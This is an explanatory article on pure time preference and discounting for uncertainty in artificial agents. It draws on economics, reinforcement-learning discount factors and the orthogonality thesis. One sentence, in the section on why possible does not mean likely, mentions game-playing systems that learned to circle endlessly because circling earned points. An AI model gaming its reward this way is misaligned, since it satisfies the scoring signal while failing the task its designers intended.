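# Pure time preference and discounting for uncertainty in artificial agents

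## What discounting the future means, and where it can come from

An agent discounts the future when it gives an outcome less weight in its decisions the later that outcome would arrive. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next month is discounting, and so is a government that gives the benefits of a flood defence in 2060 less weight than its costs this year. Economists have written about discounting since the 1830s, philosophers argue about whether it is justified, and engineers build a version of it into many programs that learn from reward. Discounting largely determines how far ahead it is worthwhile for an artificial agent to plan, so an agent that gives almost no weight to anything after next week has little reason to prepare for next year.

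An agent that favours earlier outcomes over later ones may do so for two different reasons. It may value later outcomes less because they are later. Or it may value them just as much as present ones, but doubt that they will happen, that it can foresee them, or that it will still exist to bring them about. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economic literature, uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty. It uses "time preference" only for a preference for immediate utility over delayed utility, where utility is how much an outcome is worth to the agent.

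Pure time preference, also called terminal discounting, is the lower weight an agent's values give to later outcomes simply because they are later. Its rate is written δ. Instrumental discounting is the lower weight that an agent with given values puts on later outcomes because of risk, forecasting error, limited influence or mortality. In principle, removing the uncertainty separates the two. If an agent is certain that a reward will arrive unchanged in ten years and that it will be there to receive it, any discount it still applies is pure time preference.

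In practice, pure time preference and discounting for uncertainty are easily mixed up. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Uri Benzion and others, who asked people to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds, and to say what later sum would make up for the wait. The answers implied annual discount rates between 9 and 60 percent. Some of that discounting surely reflected doubt about ever getting paid, and some may have reflected inflation or an expectation of being richer by then. Frederick and colleagues thought it possible that no pure time preference would remain once researchers controlled for such things.

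### Discount functions and discount rates

The discount function D(t) is the weight an agent gives now to an outcome at delay t, relative to the same outcome now, so D(0) is 1. If t is in years and D(10) is 0.6, the agent is indifferent between something worth 10 in ten years and something worth 6 today. The discount rate is the proportional rate at which D(t) falls with delay, or −D′(t)/D(t), where D′(t) is the slope of D(t). At a rate of 5 percent a year, an outcome loses roughly a twentieth of its remaining weight with each further year of delay.

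If the rate is the same at every delay, the function is exponential, D(t) = e^(−rt). The economist Paul Samuelson built his 1937 discounted-utility model on exponential discounting, which combined every motive that earlier writers had distinguished into a single discount rate. The main alternative is hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which Frederick and colleagues trace to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur in the 1980s. Its discount rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and declines as the delay grows.

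| Delay (years) | Exponential weight, r = 0.05 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 0.05 | Hyperbolic discount rate at that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.667 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 0.223 | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.8% |

The two agents in the table give almost the same weight to an outcome a year away, but when the outcome is a century away, the hyperbolic agent gives it about 25 times as much weight as the other does.

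People's answers to survey questions look more hyperbolic than exponential. When the economist Richard Thaler asked what sums would be as good as $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. The usual interpretation is that the rate declines with delay. But in 2001 Daniel Read found that his subjects discounted less over a two-year wait than over its three eight-month parts combined, and that they discounted each part at about the same rate. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from how finely a question divides the wait.

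The shape of the discount function determines whether an agent will stick to its plans. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per day values $110 tomorrow at $91.67 today, so it takes $100 now instead. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the present values are $14.29 and $15.28, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. After 30 days, if it still uses the same discount function, it changes its mind and takes the $100. A time-consistent agent's ranking of future options does not change merely because time passes, so this agent is not time-consistent. An exponential agent with a fixed rate is, since an extra day of delay reduces value by the same proportion whenever that day falls.

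### Hazard, survival and why the rates add

The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that the agent, or the outcome it waits for, ceases to exist, given survival so far. With a constant hazard, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−ht), because each short interval removes the same fraction of the remaining probability. Constant-rate discounting is exponential for the same reason. A hazard of 1 percent a year leaves a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years and a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred.

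John Rae, the Scottish economist who opened the subject in 1834, already recognized that danger shortens people's horizons. He observed that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, whereas "sailors and soldiers are prodigals." He could explain this without supposing that sailors cared less about being comfortable at sixty, since fewer of them expected to live that long.

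Now put the two together. Suppose an agent has a constant rate of pure time preference δ and faces a constant hazard h. If it were certain of an outcome at delay t, it would give that outcome a weight of e^(−δt). But the outcome arrives only with probability e^(−ht), and otherwise the agent gets nothing. The expected weight is the product:

e^(−δt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(δ + h)t)

So the agent behaves as if it had a single discount rate of δ + h, the sum of its pure time preference and the hazard rate. It gives an outcome fifty years away a weight of 0.37 whether δ is 2 percent and h is zero, δ is zero and h is 2 percent, or both are 1 percent.

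The result assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their probability, that it puts no value on anything that happens after the loss, and that the hazard does not depend on what it chooses. If h changes over time, the weights still multiply, and the discount rate at each moment is δ plus the hazard at that moment. An agent that is unsure how large its hazard is can end up discounting hyperbolically. Forecasting error and limited influence also reduce the weight of a later outcome without changing how much the agent cares about it, but they fit the scheme less neatly because an agent's ability to predict or affect an event need not decay at a steady rate.

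### Wanting a resource sooner

Two further reasons to want something early can look like impatience. Both concern resources such as money, not the outcomes an agent ultimately values.

One is diminishing marginal value. A person who expects to be richer later will get less out of an extra pound then than now. The standard expression of this is a formula that economists associate with the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving supplied the reasoning behind it:

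r = δ + ηg

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek define r as the discount rate on future consumption, g as the expected growth rate of consumption, and η as a measure of how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as people consume more. If consumption grows at 2 percent a year and η is 1, an extra pound loses 2 percent of its value each year even for someone with no time preference. Ramsey thought that δ should ideally be zero, and called a preference for earlier wellbeing "ethically indefensible".

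The other reason is investment: a pound in hand today can earn a return, so a perfectly patient agent may still want it now.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for officials who appraise public projects, built a discount rate of 3.5 percent by adding 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 2 percent for the wealth effect, which is Ramsey's ηg. At that rate, a benefit of £100 in thirty years counts for about £36 today. The guidance dropped the wealth effect for effects on health and life, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. That left a rate of 1.5 percent, at which the same £100 counts for about £64. The health rate is close to a real-life δ + h, although the allowance for catastrophic risk also includes a small premium for benefits that rise and fall with national income.

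The 3.5 percent figure is out of date. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3 percent, and the University of York (2026) reported that the government had adopted that headline rate. Freeman and Groom's proposal kept pure time preference at 0.5 percent, relying partly on expert opinion because good empirical estimates are scarce. It also subtracted half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, because people who might become much poorer have a reason to save. Risk can therefore lower the discount rate as well as raise it, and the simple hazard model covers only risks that eliminate the outcome.

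In this literature, the label δ can refer to a hazard rate rather than pure time preference. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1 percent a year, and Beard and Kaczmarek point out that all of it was an allowance for human extinction. In the terms defined above, Stern's pure time preference was zero and his hazard rate was 0.1 percent. Beard and Kaczmarek add that only background risk belongs in a discount rate, which matters for any agent able to affect its own prospects. If a choice changes the risk, the decision-maker should count that change directly, as a harm or benefit of the choice.

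### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program, the agent, tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In the most common formulation, the agent maximises the expected value of a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps. For each step of delay, it multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−r), where r without a subscript is the discount rate per step. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of about 0.37.

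γ sometimes reflects how patient the designers want the agent to be, but not always. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give two cases in which γ describes something real about the task, which are the time value of rewards and a chance of 1 − γ at each step that everything stops. Many tasks have neither feature, and they argue that in those tasks γ is "artificial", a part of the solution method and not of the problem.

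Engineers have practical reasons to discount anyway. Without discounting, an agent that runs forever can collect an infinite total reward, and two courses of action that both do so cannot be ranked by their totals. With γ = 0.99 and at most one unit of reward per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. Discounting also helps algorithms that start from a guess at how valuable each situation is and revise it repeatedly. When γ is below 1, each full revision multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by γ or less, so in the basic version of the method they all converge on one answer. A lower γ also reduces the random noise in the estimates from which the agent learns, but introduces some bias against distant rewards.

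These benefits trade off against performance. In an example that Dewanto and Gallagher ran with a standard learning algorithm, higher values of γ slowed learning, and lower values led to behaviour that earned less long-run average reward. A designer may therefore choose a value because training works well with it, without any view about how much next year should matter. What the trained agent ends up caring about is a separate question.

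### The orthogonality thesis

Whether a highly capable agent could have a strong pure time preference is a special case of a more general question about intelligence and goals. The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that, in principle, an agent could be more or less as intelligent as you like and still have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake and not as a means. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Capability, in the sense that matters for discounting, is slightly broader because it also includes an agent's actual power to influence the world and to keep itself in existence.

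Bostrom's qualifications "more or less" and "in principle" are deliberate. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is properly connected to its decision-making. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also presents the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that any given combination of intelligence and goals would be easy to build or likely to occur.

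Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about skill at prediction and planning, not rationality in every sense of the word. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares normally about his future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says such a man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all the thesis needs. A pure time preference is also an attitude about timing, and a much less peculiar one than indifference to Tuesdays.

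If each of the three agents with a 2 percent discount rate becomes capable enough to cut any hazard it faces to a tenth of its earlier level, the agent that discounted only because of hazard will give an outcome fifty years away a weight of 0.90, up from 0.37. The agent whose rate was 1 percent hazard and 1 percent pure time preference will go from 0.37 to 0.58, and the agent with only a pure time preference will stay at 0.37. These figures assume that greater capability lowers the hazard rate h and leaves the pure time preference δ unchanged, and both assumptions can be challenged.

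## The view that capability changes circumstances but not values

The three agents with a 2 percent discount rate came apart when the hazard fell, because the fall removed only the part of each rate that came from hazard. The separation thesis generalises that result. It holds that greater capability changes an agent's circumstances, meaning what it can foresee, what it can affect and how long it will last, and leaves alone how much it cares about later outcomes as such. A highly capable agent could then be perfectly patient, or care about nothing after next Thursday. The argument runs as follows:

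1. The weight an agent gives to a later outcome equals a terminal weight times a factor for risk and ignorance.
2. Capability acts on knowledge, influence and survival, and so on the factor for risk and ignorance.
3. By the orthogonality thesis, no level of intelligence excludes any terminal weight.
4. So as capability grows, the total discount rate tends towards δ, the rate of pure time preference, and not towards zero.

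Premise 1 restates the product e^(−δt) × e^(−ht), with the hazard term widened to include poor forecasts and weak influence. For an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability, the premise follows almost directly, though some cases need care. Suppose a man would rather inherit money now than in thirty years because he is fit enough now to enjoy it. If he values the enjoyment, the later inheritance buys less of it, and a medicine that halted ageing would remove his reason for hurry. He has a pure time preference only if he also gives less weight to an equal amount of enjoyment in thirty years.

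Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the conclusion depends on a strong version of it. The total rate approaches δ only if the hazard approaches zero, and perhaps no agent can ever rule out every asteroid or rival. If some hazard remains however capable the agent becomes, the total rate tends towards δ plus that remaining hazard.

There is also a small gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. Orthogonality is a claim about which agents could exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's thesis, Armstrong states that he will not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". Orthogonality is enough to compare agents. Among all possible agents with a δ of 2 percent, those facing less risk have total rates nearer to 2 percent. But it is not enough to predict what happens to one agent as it grows more capable, because the growth itself might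 alter δ. That prediction also requires assuming that the agent keeps its values as it improves, which many agents would have reason to do.

### Two agents with the same discount rate

Agent A has a pure time preference of 0.02 a year and faces a hazard of 0.03. Agent B has no pure time preference and faces a hazard of 0.05. Both discount at a total rate of 0.05, so they give an outcome a hundred years away a weight of e^(−5), or about 0.007. Both then become capable enough to reduce the hazard to 0.001.

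| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference δ | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hazard at first | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Weight at 100 years, at first | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Weight at 100 years, hazard 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Weight at 100 years, no hazard | 0.14 | 1 |
| Weight of the whole future, at first | 20 years | 20 years |
| Weight of the whole future, hazard 0.001 | 48 years | 1,000 years |

The last two rows give the sum of the weights at all future dates. At a constant total rate r this sum is 1/r, so at first each agent values a steady benefit that lasts forever as much as twenty years of the same benefit at full weight. Lowering the hazard raises that figure for both agents, but A's cannot exceed 1/δ, or fifty years, while B's is limited only by its remaining hazard.

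The difference would show in how the agents respond to a project that costs 1 unit now and returns 5 units in a century. At first neither accepts, since the return is worth about 0.03 units to each. With the hazard at 0.001, the return is worth 4.5 units to B, which accepts, and 0.61 to A, which refuses. Even with no hazard, A would turn down any century-long project that returned less than 7.4 times its cost. A's refusal need not rest on a mistake, since A could forecast the return as well as B does.

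### A dispute over where discounting comes from

Two commenters on an internet forum argued about whether a superintelligent machine should have a discount rate built into its values. One thought it unnecessary because several things produce discounting automatically. Agents may die before a benefit arrives, aging makes the present more valuable to them, and the distant future is hard for them to predict or influence. A chess program whose only goal is to win doesn't consider positions with promoted pawns when choosing its first move, even though its goal doesn't give the endgame less weight.

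The sceptic then pointed out that nearly everything on the list depends on what the agent can do. An agent that stopped ageing, or learned to predict and steer events further ahead, would discount less without any change to its goals. This is premise 2, and the sceptic concluded from it that designers should specify which states of the world are good and let the machine work out for itself how far ahead to look.

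The other commenter defended pure time preference and kept insisting that the list missed the point. The defender asked whether a life saved 101 years from now should count as much today as a life saved next year, and distinguished two versions of the principle that moral value does not change with time. The strong version says that the two lives have the same value as judged from today, which forces the discount rate to zero, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted. The weak version says only that a life saved next year, judged from today, has the same value as a life saved 101 years from now, judged from a century from now. This lets people at every date discount in the same way.

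The weak version doesn't determine the shape of the discount function, since even a hyperbolic agent that applies the same function afresh each day satisfies it. The defender also proposed a postulate that Yudkowsky could accept, "time invariance of moral preference", and argued that it implies exponential discounting but not a zero rate. Exponential discounting at any constant rate also satisfies the weak version, so a zero rate requires a separate argument.

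The sceptic conceded that agents can have any values, including ones that discount the future, without owing anyone a justification. The sceptic also granted that such an agent would be relatively easy to make, since a designer need only add a term for time to its ultimate values, and that natural selection had probably produced some animals of that kind. The sceptic and the defender still disagreed, mainly about whether rational and moral people have a pure time preference and whether designers should copy it into machines. The sceptic reported finding none on introspection, which is weak evidence, and the defender offered only a guess that most people would reject a rate of zero.

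Even the sceptic's main complaint about built-in discounting, that it would leave a superintelligent machine as short-sighted as its makers, relies on the separation thesis. If greater capability removed every kind of discounting, the machine would soon stop being short-sighted, and the sceptic would have little to fear.

### Two discount factors in one machine

In reinforcement learning, a researcher can vary the two kinds of discounting separately. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two values of γ. The evaluation γ is part of the problem and determines how much a reward at each delay counts towards the agent's score. The planning γ is a setting in the agent's planner, the part that computes what to do.

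An agent with a perfect model of its world does best by planning with the same γ that determines its score, and its only reason to plan with a lower γ is to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues studied agents that have to estimate their model from limited experience. If such an agent plans more short-sightedly by using a lower γ, it often gets a higher score, even though the score is still calculated with the original γ.

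The explanation is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Suppose an agent has tried an action twice and, by chance, landed somewhere good both times. A far-sighted planner may build an elaborate strategy on that result, whereas a short-sighted one hardly uses it. Jiang and colleagues made this precise by counting the policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation) that the planner could produce under some model of how the world works. At a planning γ of zero, the planner looks only at immediate reward, so it can produce just one policy, barring ties. The set of possible policies never shrinks as γ rises. In a world with ten situations and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and their theorem implies that the planner could produce at least 256 of them when γ is close enough to 1, provided the best available reward is not the same in every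 situation. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look best by luck.

They also proved an upper limit on the agent's loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as the planning γ reaches the evaluation γ. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a planning γ of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. An agent with little data therefore does better with a low γ, and the best γ rises as data increases. The limit is too loose to be used for choosing γ. With an evaluation γ of 0.99 and a planning γ of 0.9, it allows a loss from short-sighted planning alone of up to 90 times the largest reward, when no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total. *On shallow planning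 under partial observability* (2024) later tightened this kind of limit by accounting for how far the short-sighted policy departs from the far-sighted one.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten situations and two actions each, and fixed the evaluation γ at 0.99. Their agents learned from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour, then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. Losses were high at both ends of the range and lowest in between. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, as predicted, but averaged no more than about 0.65 even with the largest data sets. The planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ), is about three steps at 0.65 and a hundred at 0.99.

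More computation had a similar effect to more data. In another test, the agent had an accurate simulator of a small exploration game but could not search all of its possible futures. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead always worked best, and that number grew as the agent's simulated futures per decision increased from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. An agent can also find a good planning γ for itself. When Jiang and colleagues had the planner test candidate values on held-out data, it came close to the best fixed value at every data size.

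They note that with unlimited data, the best planning γ should equal the evaluation γ. This is the same pattern as in the separation thesis. The planning γ can be written as the evaluation γ times a correction for ignorance, so that 0.6 is 0.99 × 0.606. As knowledge improves, the correction rises from 0.606 towards 1, and the planning γ rises towards 0.99. If the designer had set the evaluation γ at 0.9, a perfect model would have raised the planning γ only to 0.9.

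The correspondence is limited because the correction for ignorance is a single setting for the whole planner, chosen because it works, and does not represent a belief that any particular reward will fail to arrive. The experimenters also chose the evaluation γ, so the results do not show that a trained agent would adopt that γ as part of its values. They do show that an agent can plan with a γ far below the one that defines its success, and that more knowledge narrows the gap.

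Later work supports the main finding. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined whether the number of candidate policies grows smoothly with γ or jumps, a question Jiang and colleagues had left open. It appears to grow gradually, which makes γ useful for adjusting it. In *POMRL* (2022), the best planning horizon was longer when the agent had more data or put more weight on correct prior knowledge of its world. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several learning methods a lower γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty that limits overfitting. How well a lower γ works depends on the data, including how much there is and how thoroughly the agent's experience covers the possible situations. *AdaGamma* (2026), which develops a γ that varies with the agent's situation, also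 notes that a large γ requires reliable long-range estimates, which are hard to get from noisy or sparse data.

The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the two roles of γ are not clearly separated in practice. Someone who finds γ = 0.95 in a program's settings cannot tell from the number whether it is part of the goal or compensates for poor estimates.

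A more accurate model does not always favour a longer horizon either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model (a learned simulator that a planner uses to try out actions) whose errors in predicting a single step differed by a factor of seven. Over short horizons, the more accurate versions planned better. Over a longer one, the two most accurate did worse than choosing actions at random, because they overshot the target. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took in, and with only three of them, the experiment could not show which difference caused the result. In premise 2, "knowledge" therefore has to mean knowledge of the long-run consequences that matter to the plan, which does not necessarily improve when single-step prediction does.

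### Whether orthogonality covers time preference

Premise 3 contains the claim about values. The standard examples of orthogonality are about what an agent wants, such as paperclips or digits of pi. Time preference is about when the agent wants them, so an argument that works for one might not work for the other.

Bostrom starts from the idea that an agent can use intelligent search to find good plans for any goal. He supports this with the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts would not by itself make an impatient agent patient. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be built so strangely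 that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires. These arguments apply to desires about timing as well as desires about paperclips.

Two of Bostrom's footnotes treat the discount rate as something that can vary between superintelligent agents. One lists a very high discount rate, which discourages investment, among the possible reasons a superintelligence with no rivals might leave some technology undeveloped. The other argues that exponential discounting would not make an agent eventually stop sending probes to gather resources from space. Suppose a probe launched at time s uses resources worth c and brings back resources worth b ten years later. At discount rate δ, its net value today is e^(−δs) × (b·e^(−10δ) − c). The launch date s affects only the first factor, so if the first probe is worth sending, so is an identical probe a million years later. Pure time preference therefore makes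 an agent reject projects whose benefits come long after the investment, but it does not make the agent passive in the far future.

Armstrong's arguments are more concrete, and the simplest applies directly to discounting. Some designs for a rational agent keep the utility function, an explicit formula that scores outcomes, separate from the machinery that predicts and plans, so a designer can replace the formula without changing the machinery. For an agent that adds up value over time, the formula is a sum of terms D(t) × u(t), where u(t) is the value of what happens at time t and D(t) is the weight given to that time. Replacing D is no harder than replacing u, and for exponential discounting it only requires changing one number, δ. Armstrong excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, but neither exclusion covers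 a constant δ.

Hyperbolic discounting fits this picture less well. A hyperbolic agent's rankings shift as time passes, so it scores whole histories by one formula today and a different one next month. Today's agent and next month's agent may each want to constrain the other's choices. Such an agent can exist, but the argument from swapping utility functions doesn't show that it would keep discounting hyperbolically.

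In another argument, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build one, they could attach it to a less capable agent with any goal, and the agent would ask about its options and take the one that best served that goal. The combined system would be superintelligent and have the weaker agent's goal. The same argument can be applied to time preference. Suppose the Oracle accurately tells two agents that one option yields 10 units of value in five years and another yields 100 in a century. An agent with a δ of 2 percent values them at 9.0 and 13.5 and chooses to wait. An agent with a δ of 5 percent values them at 7.8 and 0.7 and takes the early option.

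Armstrong also points out that anyone who denies orthogonality has to believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world agent could have, even if a human society with huge resources spent a million years trying to build one, and that no pattern of training or evolution could produce such an agent. That is hard to believe about a discount rate. HM Treasury's guidance put pure time preference at 0.5 percent. If ministers had raised it to 5 percent, officials would have forecast flood damage just as well but recommended different projects.

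Armstrong's appeal to the range of human motives is the argument that carries over least well to pure time preference. He argues that if even one person has had a goal, builders of a human-level AI could give it the same goal. People do act impatiently, but Frederick and colleagues thought it possible that no pure time preference would remain once researchers had removed the effects of uncertainty, inflation and other factors, so human behaviour does not provide a clear example to copy. The case for premise 3 therefore has to rest on the construction arguments, which are strong enough on their own.

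A different objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that pure time preference is a mistake. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* answers the parallel objection about morality. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and still not care about doing what they recommend, because under the orthogonality thesis intelligence is independent of an agent's goals, though not of its ability to reason about goals. By the same reasoning, an agent could make an excellent case for time neutrality and remain as impatient as before. This shows that understanding an argument need not change what an agent cares about, but it leaves open whether an agent that ignored such an argument would be fully rational.

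### Why possible does not mean likely

The separation thesis holds that a capable agent could have steep pure time preference, but it does not establish how likely this is. Armstrong writes that orthogonality matters in practice to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals. Real teams will use particular methods to aim for a small range of the possible goals, and the finished system may or may not have goals in that range.

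Armstrong argues forcefully against convergence, the idea that all superintelligent systems built by people would end up with one of a few goals. He is less confident in rejecting what he calls incompleteness, the idea that there are large categories of goals that no such system could have. He finds it more plausible that some goals would prove unreachable in practice. Extreme impatience could be one of these goals.

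According to Dung, a successful attack would need to show that an agent must have particular goals in order to have, or to learn, particular abilities. In reinforcement learning, the evidence so far mostly suggests that abilities and goals are independent. Researchers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward that is not too rare, and some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because circling earned points. But Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad competence that a superintelligence would need. That doubt applies naturally to time preference. An agent that gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few steps gains little, by its own valuation, from learning a skill that takes a thousand steps to pay off. A designer who could install the skill directly would avoid this problem, but one who relied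 on the agent to learn it might never get a capable agent with that δ.

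## The view that discounting comes only from risk and poor forecasting

The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that people undervalue future pleasures because "our telescopic faculty is defective". *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) quotes the passage along with Pigou's evidence, which was that past pleasures also seem smaller the further away they are. Impatience could hardly explain that, since people don't wait for pleasures they have already had. Pigou concluded that the fault is in how people see distant pleasures.

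On this view, people and animals discount because a later reward may never arrive and because they are bad at judging what it will be worth. An agent that could remove the dangers and forecast accurately would hardly discount at all. If this explains all discounting, greater capability should lower the discount rate further than the separation thesis implies. That thesis lets the total rate fall only as far as δ, though Pigou's successors can argue that δ is roughly zero to begin with. The forum sceptic's list of automatic sources of discounting was an informal version of this view. The formal version rests on two mechanisms, either of which can make a perfectly patient agent look like a hyperbolic discounter.

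### Danger of unknown size

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may eat all the fruit first. If the crows arrive at a known, constant hazard rate, the bird discounts the berries exponentially, even though it would value them as much on Friday as on Monday.

People and animals usually look more hyperbolic than that. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that the difference could come from not knowing how large the hazard is. Suppose the bird is sure that the hazard is constant and thinks small hazards more likely than large ones. Its prior, meaning its beliefs before it has any evidence, is an exponential distribution with mean k, so the density at each possible hazard h is (1/k)e^(−h/k). The fruit's overall chance of surviving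 to time t is the average of the survival probability e^(−ht) across all possible hazards, weighted by the prior. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the integral, which works out as follows:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh
= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1/k + t)h) dh
= (1/k) ÷ (1/k + t)
= 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic function, and k is now the hazard that the bird expects on average.

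Suppose an agent thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent a year. Over one year, the chance of survival is 0.91, almost the same as with a known hazard of 10 percent. Over fifty years it is 0.30, compared with 0.007 for the known hazard. Nearly all of that 0.30 comes from the possibility that the hazard is low, so the agent discounts the distant future at close to the lower rate.

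An agent like this also lowers its estimate of the hazard as the reward survives. If the reward is still there at time t, the expected hazard has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt), which equals the hyperbolic discount rate at that delay. With k at 5 percent a year, the expected hazard falls to 2 percent if the reward survives for thirty years.

Because of this learning, the agent can discount hyperbolically and still be time-consistent, meaning that it keeps to its plans. The earlier hyperbolic agent, with k = 0.2 per day, planned to wait for $110 on day 31 but then took $100 on day 30. If k is an expected hazard, thirty days without a loss reduce it to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.029 per day. On day 30 the agent then values the next day's $110 at $106.94, so it keeps waiting rather than take $100.

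Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model cannot explain procrastination. Offered the choice in February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 than an eight-hour one on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they tend to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that under Sozou's model people should instead become more determined to do it on April 1, because a chore that has not gone away in two months should seem less likely to disappear in the next two weeks. An uncertain hazard can explain why people's answers to a set of questions about different delays look hyperbolic, but not why people abandon their plans.

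Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one bush, and at first prefers to wait for blackberries, which are richer than raspberries but ripen later. Part of each fruit's appeal is the chance that it will ripen early. Each day without ripe fruit uses up some of that chance, and the bird loses more this way with the blackberries because they are worth more. As the date when the raspberries are due approaches, the bird may sensibly switch to them. Under fairly mild assumptions about the odds of early ripening, a bird with no pure time preference will reverse its preference in this way.

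At least one study has directly tested Sozou's idea. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) had 31 students choose between smaller sums now and 1,000 yen after delays of a week to 25 years, then estimate how likely they were to get the delayed money. Their estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou had assumed, and how fast they fell was associated with how much the students discounted. But students who reacted more strongly to their estimated odds did not discount significantly more, and Takahashi and colleagues concluded that doubt about payment could not account for the discounting. Because the money was imaginary and the sample small, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion.

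Cavatorta and Groom (2019) take a middle position. In their theory, people discount future payments both because of pure time preference and because they doubt that the payer will keep the promise. This doubt makes the effective discount rate decline as the wait gets longer, so a person with a constant pure time preference (δ) can appear to discount hyperbolically.

### Noisy forecasts by a patient agent

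In Gabaix and Laibson's model, every reward will arrive and the agent cares equally about all dates. But the agent has to estimate how good each reward will be, and its estimates are less accurate for later rewards.

1. A reward at delay t has a true value u. The agent simulates it mentally and gets a signal s, which equals u plus a random error. The error averages zero and its variance is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay.
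2. The agent also has a prior from experience of similar rewards, whose values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance v.
3. The best estimate combines the two. It starts at μ and moves towards the signal by a fraction D(t), giving μ + D(t) × (s − μ). The fraction is the prior variance's share of the total variance, v/(v + σ²t).
4. Dividing top and bottom by v gives D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v is the ratio of noise to signal.

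The errors average to zero, so the average estimate is μ + D(t) × (u − μ). If the prior mean μ is zero, this is D(t) × u, and the agent behaves as if it multiplied later rewards by a hyperbolic discount function. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. They prove that an economist who fitted a standard model to the agent's choices would recover D(t) and could mistake it for a preference.

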